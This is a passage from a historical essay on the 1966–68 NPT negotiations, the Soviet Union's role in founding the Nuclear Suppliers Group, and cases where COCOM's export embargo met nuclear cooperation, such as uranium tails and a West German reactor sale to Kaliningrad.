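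Foster gave the interpretations to Roshchin on 28 April 1967 and warned that Soviet opposition would cause very serious problems. Roshchin said only that unilateral interpretations would not bind the Soviet Union. Gromyko had made this outcome easier the previous September, when he insisted that the treaty state what it prohibited and not what it allowed. Washington could then argue that anything the text did not mention was legal.

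Gromyko had wanted unambiguous wording, but the two governments signed a text that they interpreted differently. The ambiguity made agreement possible in 1966 but did not settle the dispute over NATO's nuclear sharing. Selezneva writes that the Soviet Union still believed the sharing violated at least the spirit of the treaty, but it muted its criticism and kept many nuclear weapons on its own allies' territory. Since 2014 Russia has claimed that the sharing violates Articles I and II.

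### Who would inspect whom

Article III, on safeguards, took longer. In September 1966 East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept IAEA inspection if West Germany did too, and the Soviet Union supported the offer. This was the first sign of serious communist interest in safeguards.

West Germany already had inspectors, but they came from Euratom, the atomic energy community of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The United States considered Euratom's safeguards equivalent to the IAEA's, but Soviet diplomats called them inspection by allies. Euratom members worried that IAEA inspectors might steal industrial secrets, and that France would gain an advantage because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it would not have to admit them.

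Foster tried several compromises in 1967. In January he proposed that non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards "as soon as practicable". Moscow found this too weak, and the Euratom countries feared it would break up their organisation. In March the United States showed its allies a draft under which the IAEA would check Euratom's inspections. If the two bodies had not agreed on a procedure within three years, the IAEA would inspect the countries directly. The Euratom members refused this "guillotine", so the Americans adopted a German text that kept the deadline but removed the penalty. Roshchin rejected that version in April, saying the Soviet Union could not accept Euratom safeguards in the treaty even if the IAEA verified them.

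The Soviet Union also refused to admit inspectors to its own plants. Rusk suggested to Gromyko that both powers accept them, because this would impress Japan and India, which were worried about discrimination. Gromyko answered that the Americans could admit inspectors if they wished, but the Soviet Union would not.

The sponsors then decided to present the treaty without Article III, the safeguards article, which would be added later. In June Foster offered to submit the draft as a joint recommendation. Moscow did not respond for nearly two months, apparently because of the Arab–Israeli war, and it declined to make a joint submission. On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts.

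The Soviet Union offered a compromise on 1 September. According to the contents list of a history of the talks released by the State Department (2018), West Germany, Italy and Japan then raised objections, Rusk and Gromyko held more meetings, Euratom put forward five principles on 24 October, and the United States made a new proposal on 2 November. The sponsors submitted identical drafts with a complete Article III on 18 January 1968.

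Under the final text, every non-nuclear party must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but may do so "either individually or together with other States". Euratom's members could therefore negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectors, and the Soviet Union did not have to approve a text that mentioned Euratom. States that joined at the start had to begin negotiations within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring the agreement into effect within 18 months of starting them.

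On 11 March 1968 Washington and Moscow replaced their parallel texts with a joint draft. They made further changes at the General Assembly, which endorsed the treaty in June. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

### What the formal roles gave Moscow

The negotiations took place in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The committee had five Western, five communist and eight nonaligned members, though France stayed away. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired it, which gave Moscow equal rank with Washington and a large say over which proposals went into the treaty.

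Gromyko wanted the nuclear powers to settle the text first and tell the committee about their progress at a suitable time. The American and Soviet co-chairmen largely worked that way. After August 1967 other countries sent them what the arms control agency called an avalanche of amendments, and the two decided between themselves which to accept. They adopted a Mexican article on regional nuclear-free zones and revised the article on peaceful uses along lines Mexico had proposed, but rejected a Brazilian proposal to let non-nuclear states develop nuclear explosives for civil engineering. Soviet negotiators would not let the committee see the agreed changes until the two sides had settled the safeguards article.

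The sponsors were wary of any forum they did not run. In 1966 Pakistan proposed a conference of non-nuclear states to discuss security, peaceful nuclear explosions and other matters. Washington and Moscow both had serious doubts about the conference because it could threaten their own negotiations. Both abstained on the resolution, which passed.

Many nonaligned governments wanted a promise that nuclear powers would not attack them. In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered a ban on using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had none on their territory. The offer was popular, but it was awkward for Washington because the ban would not have protected West Germany and other allies that hosted American nuclear weapons. The United States kept the ban out of the treaty.

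The joint assurance grew out of a declaration that Soviet diplomats had drafted for India in February 1967. It said that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state would create a "qualitatively new situation" in which the Security Council, especially its nuclear-armed permanent members, must act. Rusk told Gromyko that an American promise to India could lead to war between the superpowers if the Soviet Union supported China in a war against India. He preferred a Security Council resolution. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made matching declarations, and the council welcomed their intention to help any non-nuclear party to the treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons.

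The assurance was weak because each sponsor could veto action by the council. But it presented the Soviet Union as a protector of other countries, including some allied to the United States. India was not satisfied and did not sign the treaty.

The same three governments became the treaty's depositaries. They were to receive ratifications in their own capitals, circulate proposed amendments and convene the first review conference. Having several depositaries let governments that did not recognise each other join the same treaty. East Germany, which the United States did not recognise, signed in Moscow.

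Foster had also privately suggested to Roshchin that neither country deposit its ratification until they had consulted about which important non-nuclear states would join. The two countries deposited their ratifications on the same day, 5 March 1970, and the treaty entered into force.

### Who carried the burden

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by banning the transfer of nuclear weapons, since neither wanted to share its weapons anyway. Rusk told Gromyko that American opposition to providing them was "quite harsh and selfish", and that the two countries would not have needed a treaty if the matter had concerned only them. The ban did strain Washington's relations with its allies, and both powers gave up the option of providing nuclear weapons to a friendly country later. The Soviet Union had promised China help with nuclear weapons in the 1950s but ended the cooperation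 when the two fell out.

Non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. The arms control agency's history describes how their governments tried to get more in return. The table compares some of their main requests with the treaty's final terms.

| What non-nuclear governments sought | What they got |
|---|---|
| An end to nuclear tests, or to production of material for bombs | A promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
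| Inspection of nuclear powers' civilian plants | No requirement; the United States and Britain made voluntary offers |
| A pledge that nuclear powers would not attack them with nuclear weapons | No pledge in the treaty; a Security Council resolution on assistance |
| The right to develop explosives for civil engineering | A ban, with a promise that nuclear powers would share the benefits of such explosions |
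| A way out if disarmament made no progress | A review conference after five years and a decision on extension after 25 |
| Protection from amendments they opposed | Amendments bind only states that ratify them, but any nuclear-weapon party can block one |

India, Burma and Romania wanted the treaty to include concrete disarmament measures, but they failed because the United States and the Soviet Union jointly opposed them. Mexico proposed a milder article that mentioned a test ban. The American and Soviet co-chairmen removed that mention and agreed on the general duty to negotiate that became Article VI. The final version refers to ending the arms race "at an early date" but sets no deadline or numerical target.

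The treaty therefore placed no limit on how many warheads or missiles the two sponsors could build. The United States tried to start separate talks on missile numbers in 1967. At Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, Johnson told Kosygin that McNamara was ready to meet the Soviets at any time in any of three cities. Kosygin replied that he would have to consult Moscow. In September American officials drafted a proposal to freeze the number of offensive missile launchers, but the government took no formal action on it.

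### Whether either side tied the treaty to trade

On 7 October 1966, after Rusk's talks with Gromyko and before Gromyko's meeting with the president, Johnson told a conference of editorial writers in New York that the United States would reduce export controls on hundreds of non-strategic items in trade with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The change affected controls that the United States imposed alone, and COCOM's embargo on strategic goods stayed in place.

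The surviving documents do not support reading the speech as a reward for progress on the treaty, although the timing makes it look like one. Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson drafted the talking points for Johnson's meeting with Gromyko on 10 October, which appear in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for President Johnson* (1966). He listed nonproliferation second and trade seventh, in the same item as a consular agreement. On nonproliferation, he advised Johnson to stress that time was running out. On trade, he suggested only that Johnson might mention his intention to seek action from Congress. He did not propose offering one in exchange for the other.

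Gromyko told reporters after the meeting that nonproliferation had been the "number one question" among the disarmament subjects they discussed, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Gromyko, Johnson Talk On A-Spread*. Johnson described the meeting to Senator William Fulbright by telephone the next day. The LBJ Library's *Telephone conversation # 10941, sound recording, LBJ and WILLIAM FULBRIGHT* (1966) lists the subjects, which include the treaty, Vietnam and fishing but not trade.

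The Soviet account of that autumn's talks does not mention trade either. It summarises only what the ministers said about nonproliferation, so they may well have discussed trade separately. But a Soviet demand for looser export controls in return for the treaty would have belonged there. The bargains that the arms control agency describes were all about the treaty's own terms. For example, Foster reluctantly accepted the Soviet procedure for amendments, and in return Moscow accepted a review conference.

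Johnson's administration did not object to linkage in principle. In 1965, a committee of private citizens under the industrialist J. Irwin Miller recommended that the president have authority to use trade to drive "hard, realistic political bargains" with European communist countries. The administration endorsed the idea and in May 1966 sent Congress a bill that would have let the administration offer lower tariffs, according to the Office of the Historian, but Congress never passed it. Johnson therefore lacked one of the most valuable trade concessions he might have offered. The main political aims officials discussed were liberalisation in the communist countries and greater independence from Moscow for Eastern Europe. When some departments wanted something in return for farm-machinery sales in 1964, they suggested agreements on patents and copyrights.

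Both sponsors also had a reason to keep the treaty separate from other issues. Rusk and Gromyko complained to each other that India and other countries were attaching conditions to it, and Gromyko thought there might be no treaty if this continued. A Soviet demand for computers would have been one more condition. Moscow did link issues elsewhere. At Glassboro, Kosygin saw no chance for disarmament while the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East continued.

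The embargo was active at the time. In September 1967, the month the Soviet Union offered its compromise on safeguards, the United States vetoed British and French requests in COCOM to sell computer equipment to Czechoslovakia. The Article III negotiations continued and produced a text four months later.

### China stays out

China had tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, so it could have joined the treaty on the same terms as the Soviet Union, but it refused.

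In June 1968 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, denounced the treaty as a fraud that the two superpowers had devised together. China accused them of trying to preserve a nuclear monopoly, since they could keep building nuclear weapons while other countries gave up the right to defend themselves with them. It also said that the sponsors' security assurances would make non-nuclear states their dependants. It had attacked the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty on similar grounds. In its occasional talks with American diplomats in Warsaw, China cited the Vietnam War as a reason not to pursue arms control.

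The embargo was not among China's main stated objections, although it was harsher than the one on the Soviet Union. The United States banned almost all trade with China from 1950 to 1971, and Johnson offered China nothing in his speech. COCOM's members had dropped their stricter rules for China in 1957, but in the late 1960s Washington pressed them to bring such rules back. American officials thought export controls could damage China more because it was less developed, and would isolate it further from other communist countries.

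China's refusal is weak evidence that a strict embargo prevents cooperation, because its leaders had other strong reasons to reject the treaty. China had broken with Moscow and had no part in writing the text, and the government in Taiwan still held its seat at the United Nations. It could also see that the treaty's sponsors were working against it. In 1964 Rusk sought permission to offer Gromyko concessions on the NATO fleet in return for Soviet help in keeping China from getting the bomb. In a memorandum for Johnson two years later, Thompson listed worsening the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing as an objective of Johnson's meeting with Gromyko, and predicted that China would accuse the Soviets of collusion just because the meeting took place.

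China finally joined the treaty in March 1992, two years before COCOM closed.

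## How the Soviet Union became a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The NPT entered into force in 1970. Its safeguards rule for nuclear exports, in Article III, covered equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, but the treaty did not define that phrase. A complete reactor clearly qualified, but a pump or a coil of special tubing might not. Exporters had to agree on what the rule meant before they could apply it, and a government that read it strictly could lose a sale to one that read it loosely.

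### The trigger list

Fifteen supplier countries met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a definition. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings, and the group became known as the Zangger Committee. According to the committee's *History*, the members also wanted export conditions that would keep commercial competition fair. In 1972 they agreed on two memoranda, one listing nuclear materials and the other equipment, which became the trigger list. A non-nuclear state that bought a listed item had to keep the nuclear material involved out of explosives, accept IAEA safeguards, and re-export the item only to countries that accepted safeguards on it.

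The list had no legal force of its own. As in COCOM, each government applied it through its own export laws.

The Soviet Union did not attend the committee and negotiated the list through American diplomats. In early 1973 Soviet officials presented their own list, asked for clarification of some of the committee's items and proposed additions, according to a British Foreign Office file, *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023). They did not plan to attend the committee's March meeting but said they might later consider meeting a group of other exporters. In letters dated 22 August 1974, the Soviet Union, the United States and six other countries informed the IAEA of their export commitments, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material*. The Soviet Union had therefore accepted common export rules with Western governments before it attended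 a suppliers' meeting with them.

The Soviet Union had also questioned whether Washington was following the treaty. The first safeguards agreements were due by 1 March 1972, and American officials thought the deadline applied to their fuel shipments to countries that had not yet joined the treaty. Euratom's members, which received enriched uranium from the United States, were going to miss the deadline because they had argued among themselves and begun negotiating with the IAEA only in September 1971. In December 1971, two State Department officials, Pollack and Hillenbrand, proposed in *Action Memorandum From the Director* to apply a "rule of reason" and keep delivering fuel while the negotiations went on. They had indications that the Soviet Union might use the threat of a fuel cut-off to hurry the Euratom countries into ratifying the treaty.

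In April 1972 Soviet diplomats complained that the deliveries might violate the treaty. When an American official delivered the reply, his Soviet counterpart seemed relaxed and said that Moscow had wanted to make a technical point, according to *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff*. The Soviet Union had a reasonable legal case and could have embarrassed Washington with it. But Pollack and Hillenbrand had predicted that cutting off the deliveries would help the treaty's opponents in West Germany, and Moscow cared more about getting West Germany into the treaty than about winning the argument.

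### India's explosion and the approach to Moscow

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium in the device came from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had supplied heavy water, which that type of reactor needs. Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed, and the reactor was not under safeguards. Secretary of State Kissinger admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

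The trigger list did not cover the technology for enrichment or reprocessing, the two ways to make material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. France had not yet joined the treaty or the Zangger Committee.

At a staff meeting on 2 August 1974, Kissinger decided to organise the main suppliers, starting by approaching Moscow and Paris. According to the National Security Archive, he was reluctant to have the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" when other countries had more to fear from new nuclear powers. He chose a small, discreet conference over a large public one.

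His advisers took Soviet participation for granted. The Soviet Union had followed the norms of the treaty it co-sponsored, and though it was not yet a major exporter, it could become one. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) likewise calls its inclusion a "foregone conclusion". The advisers were less sure how Moscow would feel about being the only communist government among American allies. They suggested presenting the group as the core of a larger one that Soviet allies could join.

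Kissinger raised the idea with Foreign Minister Gromyko, who visited President Ford on 20 September. Kissinger said the difficulty was that countries competed to sell reactors. France had sold four to Iran, and he did not know on what terms. According to the Office of the Historian, he proposed that the two powers first agree on safeguards between themselves and then go to the Europeans. He also said Gromyko would not want some Soviet allies to suspect a "condominium", meaning joint rule by the superpowers. Gromyko replied with a smile that this was no problem with "our real allies".

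In October the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, consulted Soviet officials in detail. The Ford Library's *Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation* reports that they were completely willing to go beyond the trigger list and discuss enrichment and reprocessing technology, as well as special limits on sales to regions such as the Middle East. They also wanted to discuss the coming NPT review conference, how to get more countries to join the treaty, and faults in the IAEA's organisation. Stoessel said those subjects belonged in other talks, and the Soviet officials reluctantly agreed.

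The two sides differed more over who should take part. Gromyko's earlier note had suggested that Moscow might prefer to deal with Washington alone. Stoessel argued that other exporters could get around a two-power agreement. The Soviet side was noncommittal until Igor Morokhov, a senior atomic energy official, said he personally favoured a conference.

The talks support Deputy Secretary Ingersoll's judgement that Soviet export policy was no laxer than American policy. But the Soviet Union had few nuclear exports to lose by being strict, whereas France and West Germany were being asked to limit sales they were about to make.

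### The trade agreement collapses

By 21 December 1974, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend a suppliers' meeting. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, including France, and neither France nor Japan had answered. The Soviet Union had therefore accepted before these three countries, all US partners in COCOM.

In January 1975 the Soviet Union rejected a trade agreement that it had signed with the United States in 1972. The agreement was supposed to give Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, the normal tariff rates that the United States gave most trading partners. Congress made that status conditional on freer emigration through the Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act that Ford signed on 3 January. The amendment was partly a response to a Soviet tax on educated people who wanted to leave, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews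 In Former Soviet Union*.

Kissinger had reached an informal understanding about emigration with the amendment's sponsor, Senator Henry Jackson, in October. Gromyko objected in a letter he handed Kissinger that month. When TASS later reported the letter, Kissinger complained angrily to a Soviet diplomat that this could stop the bill from passing. The diplomat replied that the bill was an open attempt to interfere in Soviet internal affairs, according to his own account in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. On 14 January Kissinger announced that Moscow would not bring the trade agreement into force. JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975) reported the surprise in Congress.

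A new limit on American government export credits may have contributed as much to the agreement's collapse as the dispute over emigration. JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due* reported that more than 100 Soviet Jews signed a letter blaming the collapse on the limit, which they put at $300 million a year. They wanted to keep up the pressure for emigration, so they had a reason to clear the amendment of blame. In either case, Congress had made the agreement worth less to Moscow than Soviet leaders had expected.

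Nuclear diplomacy continued regardless. American and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow from 10 February to 22 March to discuss peaceful nuclear explosions, and Kissinger and Gromyko met in Geneva in mid-February, according to the Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had scheduled talks for 21 April to prepare for the NPT review conference. On 23 April, a Soviet delegation attended the first suppliers' meeting in London.

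Moscow could easily have stayed away in protest. The meeting was an American project, it was secret, and the group had no rules yet, so withdrawing would have hurt Washington without breaking any Soviet commitment. Moscow's attendance is good evidence that it kept nuclear cooperation separate from this trade dispute. It is weaker evidence that Moscow kept such cooperation separate from COCOM, because the dispute was over tariffs and credits. Moscow's grievance was also mainly with Congress, and Ford promised on 21 January to work with Congress on the parts of the law that might have caused the Soviet rejection, so Moscow had little reason to punish his administration.

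### What the suppliers agreed

France was the hardest member to recruit. Its officials worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and about being outvoted and made to look like a renegade. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France. In April 1975 Kissinger accepted the French conditions that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential.

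French officials also told the British that they did not want a COCOM for nuclear technology, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a history based on British archives. The nuclear suppliers agreed on common conditions but left each government to decide on its own sales, without a veto like COCOM's.

At the London meeting, the participants generally agreed on several conditions, including a ban on using exports for explosives and IAEA safeguards on exported items. They disagreed about enrichment and reprocessing. They met again in June and September and settled their guidelines in November. The table compares these guidelines with the five points the United States had circulated in 1974, using the accounts by Stewart and the National Security Archive.

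| American proposal, 1974 | Guidelines, November 1975 |
|---|---|
| Supply only under agreements on peaceful use | Buyer's government promises not to make nuclear explosives |
| IAEA safeguards on nuclear supplies | Safeguards on trigger-list exports, but not on all of the buyer's facilities |
| Special restraint on weapons-grade material, enrichment and reprocessing | "Restraint" in such sales; exporter needs to consent to enrichment above 20%; multinational plants encouraged but optional |
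| Physical protection of material and plants | Physical protection required |
| Strict conditions for unstable regions | Suppliers consult each other on sensitive sales |

The guidelines dealt with the gap over know-how by including in their trigger list the knowledge needed to run a gas centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. Elliott and Lodal expected the agreement to require safeguards on both plants if a country bought one enrichment plant and built a copy. The guidelines did not cover dual-use equipment.

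The group's guidelines applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Stewart thinks this protected the interests of the nuclear powers, and British officials explicitly wanted to preserve Britain's own status. Because the Soviet Union was a nuclear-weapon state, joining the group placed no new conditions on what it bought from the West. COCOM still controlled those purchases, including the reactors that French and German firms hoped to sell to the Soviets.

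The guidelines also allowed the deals that most worried Washington. West Germany could supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France could sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. American officials doubted that such plants made economic sense for the buyers. Sonnenfeldt, Lodal and Elliott wrote in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)* that a buyer could divert enough plutonium for several bombs a year even under safeguards.

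Elliott and Lodal nevertheless considered the outcome a significant accomplishment, since a year earlier Washington had not known whether France would require any safeguards. They advised against pressing for more because the United States had little leverage over France or West Germany and had promised not to isolate France, and because the talks might collapse.

### Safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities

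The main dispute was over "full-scope" safeguards. Under the guidelines, a buyer had to admit inspectors to an imported reactor but not to one it had built itself. Full-scope safeguards would have required the buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors before it could import any nuclear items. Parties to the NPT had already accepted such inspections, so the rule would have affected countries outside the treaty, such as India, Pakistan and Brazil.

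Canada pushed hardest to require full-scope safeguards. France called the requirement "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", which it had refused to accept for itself. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials thought that four of the seven suppliers supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would follow if France did. They considered a compromise based on "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. France favoured a version of this, but the participants could not agree on the wording and promised only to consider the question later.

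Soviet officials were difficult partners in 1976. They told the British that some American proposals were impractical and that the IAEA should take steps at the same time, according to *Pages 4-5 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023). *Pages 26-32 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023) records another conversation that year, in which Morokhov said recent American actions had discouraged him and mentioned a Soviet protest about a safeguards paper circulated in Vienna.

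But on full-scope safeguards the Soviet Union took the stricter position. At the group's seventh meeting, in April 1977, it proposed a joint draft with Britain that would have added the requirement to the guidelines. Most delegations except the French supported it, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*. The National Security Archive says West Germany also opposed it. President Carter's new administration had by then reversed Kissinger's policy and was lobbying for the rule. The United States and Britain therefore sided with the Soviet Union against France and West Germany.

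This is some of the clearest evidence of the Soviet Union acting as a co-guarantor, because it was trying to tighten a rule that its partners had left weak. It also stood to gain, since the rule would have restricted West German nuclear exports without affecting Soviet facilities, which were exempt.

### New members and the charge of a cartel

In 1976 the group admitted Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Washington had suggested in 1974 that new members might include Soviet allies, and three of these seven were. Switzerland joined in 1977, after ratifying the NPT, bringing the membership to fifteen.

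The United States would not discuss everything in front of Soviet delegates. It was reluctant to invite Brazil, partly because it did not want to expose its talks with the Brazilians to Moscow. In 1976 the Soviet news agency TASS criticised West Germany's deal with Brazil and a French deal with South Africa, in what British diplomats identified as the first explicit Soviet press reference to the London Club, according to *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976*.

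The members discussed inviting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. This left them open to the objection France had raised at the start. Developing countries saw the group as a secret cartel in which governments that already had nuclear technology decided who else could get it. Buyers had no say in rules that limited the access Article IV of the NPT had promised to the treaty's parties.

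American planning lends the complaint some support. In April 1975 Sonnenfeldt and his colleagues advised Kissinger to discuss limits on reprocessing with the suppliers and not at the NPT review conference. They wrote that most participants at the conference would probably think the United States was trying to avoid its duty to share technology.

The suppliers answered that they were applying an existing obligation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* describes the aim as a consistent interpretation of Article III of the NPT, after India had shown that technology transferred for peaceful purposes could be misused. France also insisted that the guidelines treat buyers inside and outside the treaty alike, to avoid discrimination.

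That answer works for the trigger list, since Article III did require safeguards on exports. It works less well for "restraint" on enrichment and reprocessing, because a supplier could refuse such technology even to a country that had joined the NPT and accepted inspection everywhere. Still, the group was not an ordinary commercial cartel, because its members competed for reactor sales and did not fix prices or divide up markets. French officials wanted common rules partly so that no supplier could win business by offering laxer safeguards.

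Secrecy made the charge harder to answer, especially after details leaked to the press. At their meeting on 20–21 September 1977, the members agreed to publish the guidelines. The State Department had hesitated because the guidelines lacked full-scope safeguards, but it wanted to calm fears of a secret cartel. The IAEA published them in February 1978.

### Fourteen years without a full meeting

The group's September 1977 meeting was its last until 1991. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany wanted the meetings to continue, but France argued that another would revive developing countries' suspicions and that the group had already achieved its purpose. The Carter administration had turned to stopping reprocessing and had started a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, who ran the administration's nonproliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had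 kicked the dispute over full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

During the pause, Pakistan was buying dual-use parts for a centrifuge plant. In 1978 British officials tried to stop sales of inverters, which control the electricity supply to motors and have many ordinary uses. Because the suppliers were not meeting, the officials approached other manufacturing countries one by one, but left out the Soviet Union. An internal British note acknowledged Moscow's "generally tough position on non-proliferation questions" but warned that Moscow might exploit the information politically. Britain feared at the time that Pakistan would move closer to the Soviet Union.

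Stewart argues that regular meetings could have produced systematic controls on such parts much earlier. That seems likely, although France's preference for informal contacts and British mistrust of Moscow would have been obstacles.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme brought the suppliers back together in The Hague in March 1991. Moscow at first wanted major customers such as India to be included, but then welcomed the renewed meetings anyway. France was moving towards joining the NPT and no longer opposed full-scope safeguards. In 1992 the group made these safeguards a condition of new nuclear exports and adopted controls on dual-use goods. By then Russia had taken the Soviet Union's place. In 1994 its supply of enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant to India raised concerns that it was not following the new safeguards rule.

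## Where the embargo and nuclear cooperation met

The nuclear suppliers' guidelines covered sales to third states, and COCOM's embargo covered sales to communist ones. Most exports to the Soviet Union raised only the embargo issue. But officials in Washington had to weigh both policies in a single decision when the Soviet Union sold a nuclear service to Western firms, tried to buy a reactor or large computers from them, or did technical work with the United States.

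### Leftover uranium

By 1974 companies in several Western countries were paying the Soviet Union to enrich uranium for their reactors. The customer supplied natural uranium, and the Soviet plant sent back a smaller amount of reactor-grade material. Kissinger, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 250*, told the agencies that President Nixon would stay neutral on these deals but wanted to ask some allies whether they should limit their purchases to avoid depending on Soviet supply. Nixon also ordered a study of what should happen to the leftover uranium, known as tails.

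An enrichment plant divides its feed into two streams. The product contains more of the isotope uranium-235 than the feed did, and the tails contain less. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the quantities must satisfy two equations. For fuel with 3 per cent uranium-235 and tails with 0.2 per cent, these are:

- feed = product + tails
- 0.711% × feed = 3% × product + 0.2% × tails

Natural uranium is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, so 1 kg of product requires (3 − 0.2) ÷ (0.711 − 0.2) = 5.48 kg of feed.

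| | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 5.48 kg | 0.711% | 39 g |
| Product | 1.00 kg | 3% | 30 g |
| Tails | 4.48 kg | 0.2% | 9 g |

A customer that had to take the tails home would ship and store about four and a half kilograms of unwanted uranium for each kilogram of fuel.

The tails still contain almost a quarter of the original uranium-235, and a plant can recover some of it by enriching them again. The work required, measured in separative work units, rises steeply as the concentration falls. The kilogram of fuel in the table takes about 4.3 units. Recovering a kilogram of natural-grade uranium takes about 0.8 units if the plant strips tails from 0.3 per cent down to 0.2, but about 2.3 units if it strips them from 0.2 down to 0.1. Tails at 0.2 per cent are therefore worth enriching again only for a country that is very short of uranium ore.

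COCOM's members disagreed about whether the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, had to come back from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union let the customer choose. West Germany, Britain and France considered the tails waste and resented the cost of shipping and storing them, as Kissinger reported to President Ford in *Returning Depleted Uranium from the USSR*. The United States wanted them returned because they might add usefully to the Soviet uranium supply. An interagency committee could not determine whether they would, because it did not know how much uranium the Soviet Union had.

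The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep insisting that tails be returned. Defense also feared that conceding this would weaken American resolve on the embargo of nuclear materials in general. The arms control agency and two economic bodies would have let customers leave tails of 0.2 per cent or less. The State Department proposed defending the existing position and compromising if the allies put up significant opposition.

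Kissinger backed the State Department for two reasons, both concerning the allies. COCOM was reviewing its lists, and the United States was trying to prevent looser controls on computers despite unsympathetic partners, especially the British. Kissinger thought a concession on tails, which mattered less, might help. He also told Ford that the new nonproliferation strategy would depend on close collaboration among the nuclear suppliers. Washington should therefore not override its allies' interests in COCOM unless US security required it, and he thought it did not in this case.

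Ford agreed. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 275*, Kissinger instructed the agencies to seek the return of all tails but authorised them to settle for the return of only those above 0.2 per cent. He also told them to maintain a cooperative atmosphere on nuclear matters within COCOM.

These papers are unusually direct evidence that nonproliferation made the United States more flexible about the embargo. But Kissinger wanted the goodwill of West Germany, Britain and France, not of the Soviet Union, which had asked for nothing and was content with either rule. He was also offering a small relaxation partly to protect the much more important restrictions on computers, so the decision doesn't show a general softening of the embargo.

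### A German reactor at Kaliningrad

The West German reactor sale was much bigger. Kraftwerk Union, a German manufacturer, wanted to build a 1,300-megawatt nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad, on the Baltic coast, for $540 million. According to the *Options Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group*, written by an interagency group under the National Security Council, West Germany would also sell the Soviet Union 550 tonnes of natural uranium for $75 million. Soviet plants would enrich the uranium and send it back to Germany, where the manufacturer would make it into fuel. Enriching that much uranium to 3 per cent uranium-235, with 0.2 per cent left in the depleted uranium, or tails, yields about 100 tonnes of fuel and 450 tonnes of tails.

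The Soviet Union would pay in electricity, sent through Poland and East Germany to West Berlin and West Germany. Chancellor Schmidt valued the project mainly for political reasons. East German territory surrounded West Berlin, and he saw the power line as the most concrete Soviet acknowledgement yet of the city's ties to West Germany. Because the same line would supply West Berlin and West Germany, Moscow could not cut off one without the other.

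Reactors were on COCOM's embargo list, so West Germany's proposed reactor sale to the Soviet Union needed an exception. The United States and Britain at first refused one unless the Soviet Union accepted IAEA safeguards. In *FRG Reactor Sale to the USSR*, Kissinger told Ford that every other COCOM member was now prepared to approve, so Britain had evidently dropped its objection.

Officials saw little danger that Moscow would divert the plutonium, since it had plenty of its own. They worried more about the transfer of know-how. German and Soviet engineers would be in contact for years, and the Soviets might learn skills useful for submarine reactors. The options paper mentions "black art" engineering, the practical tricks that manufacturers don't write down. Soviet reactor builders lagged in welding, instrumentation and quality control, which Moscow may have hoped to improve. Kissinger was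 less worried about this sale, because the technology was unclassified and dated from before 1968, but he saw a possible problem if it became a precedent for selling more advanced designs.

Safeguards would not have reduced that risk, because inspectors cannot stop engineers from learning to make better welds. Washington insisted on them because uniform treatment made the NPT look less unfair to the countries that had given up the bomb, and it also required them on its own nuclear exports to Britain, France and China. It was therefore using COCOM's veto to support nonproliferation policy, which made the embargo stricter.

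In its options paper, the working group doubted that this could last. The allies had agreed to COCOM for strategic purposes, and using a veto for another purpose might weaken COCOM. German newspapers were already accusing the United States of blocking the sale to help its own reactor industry, and French officials hinted at the same suspicion. The group also feared that West Germany might go ahead with the sale despite a veto.

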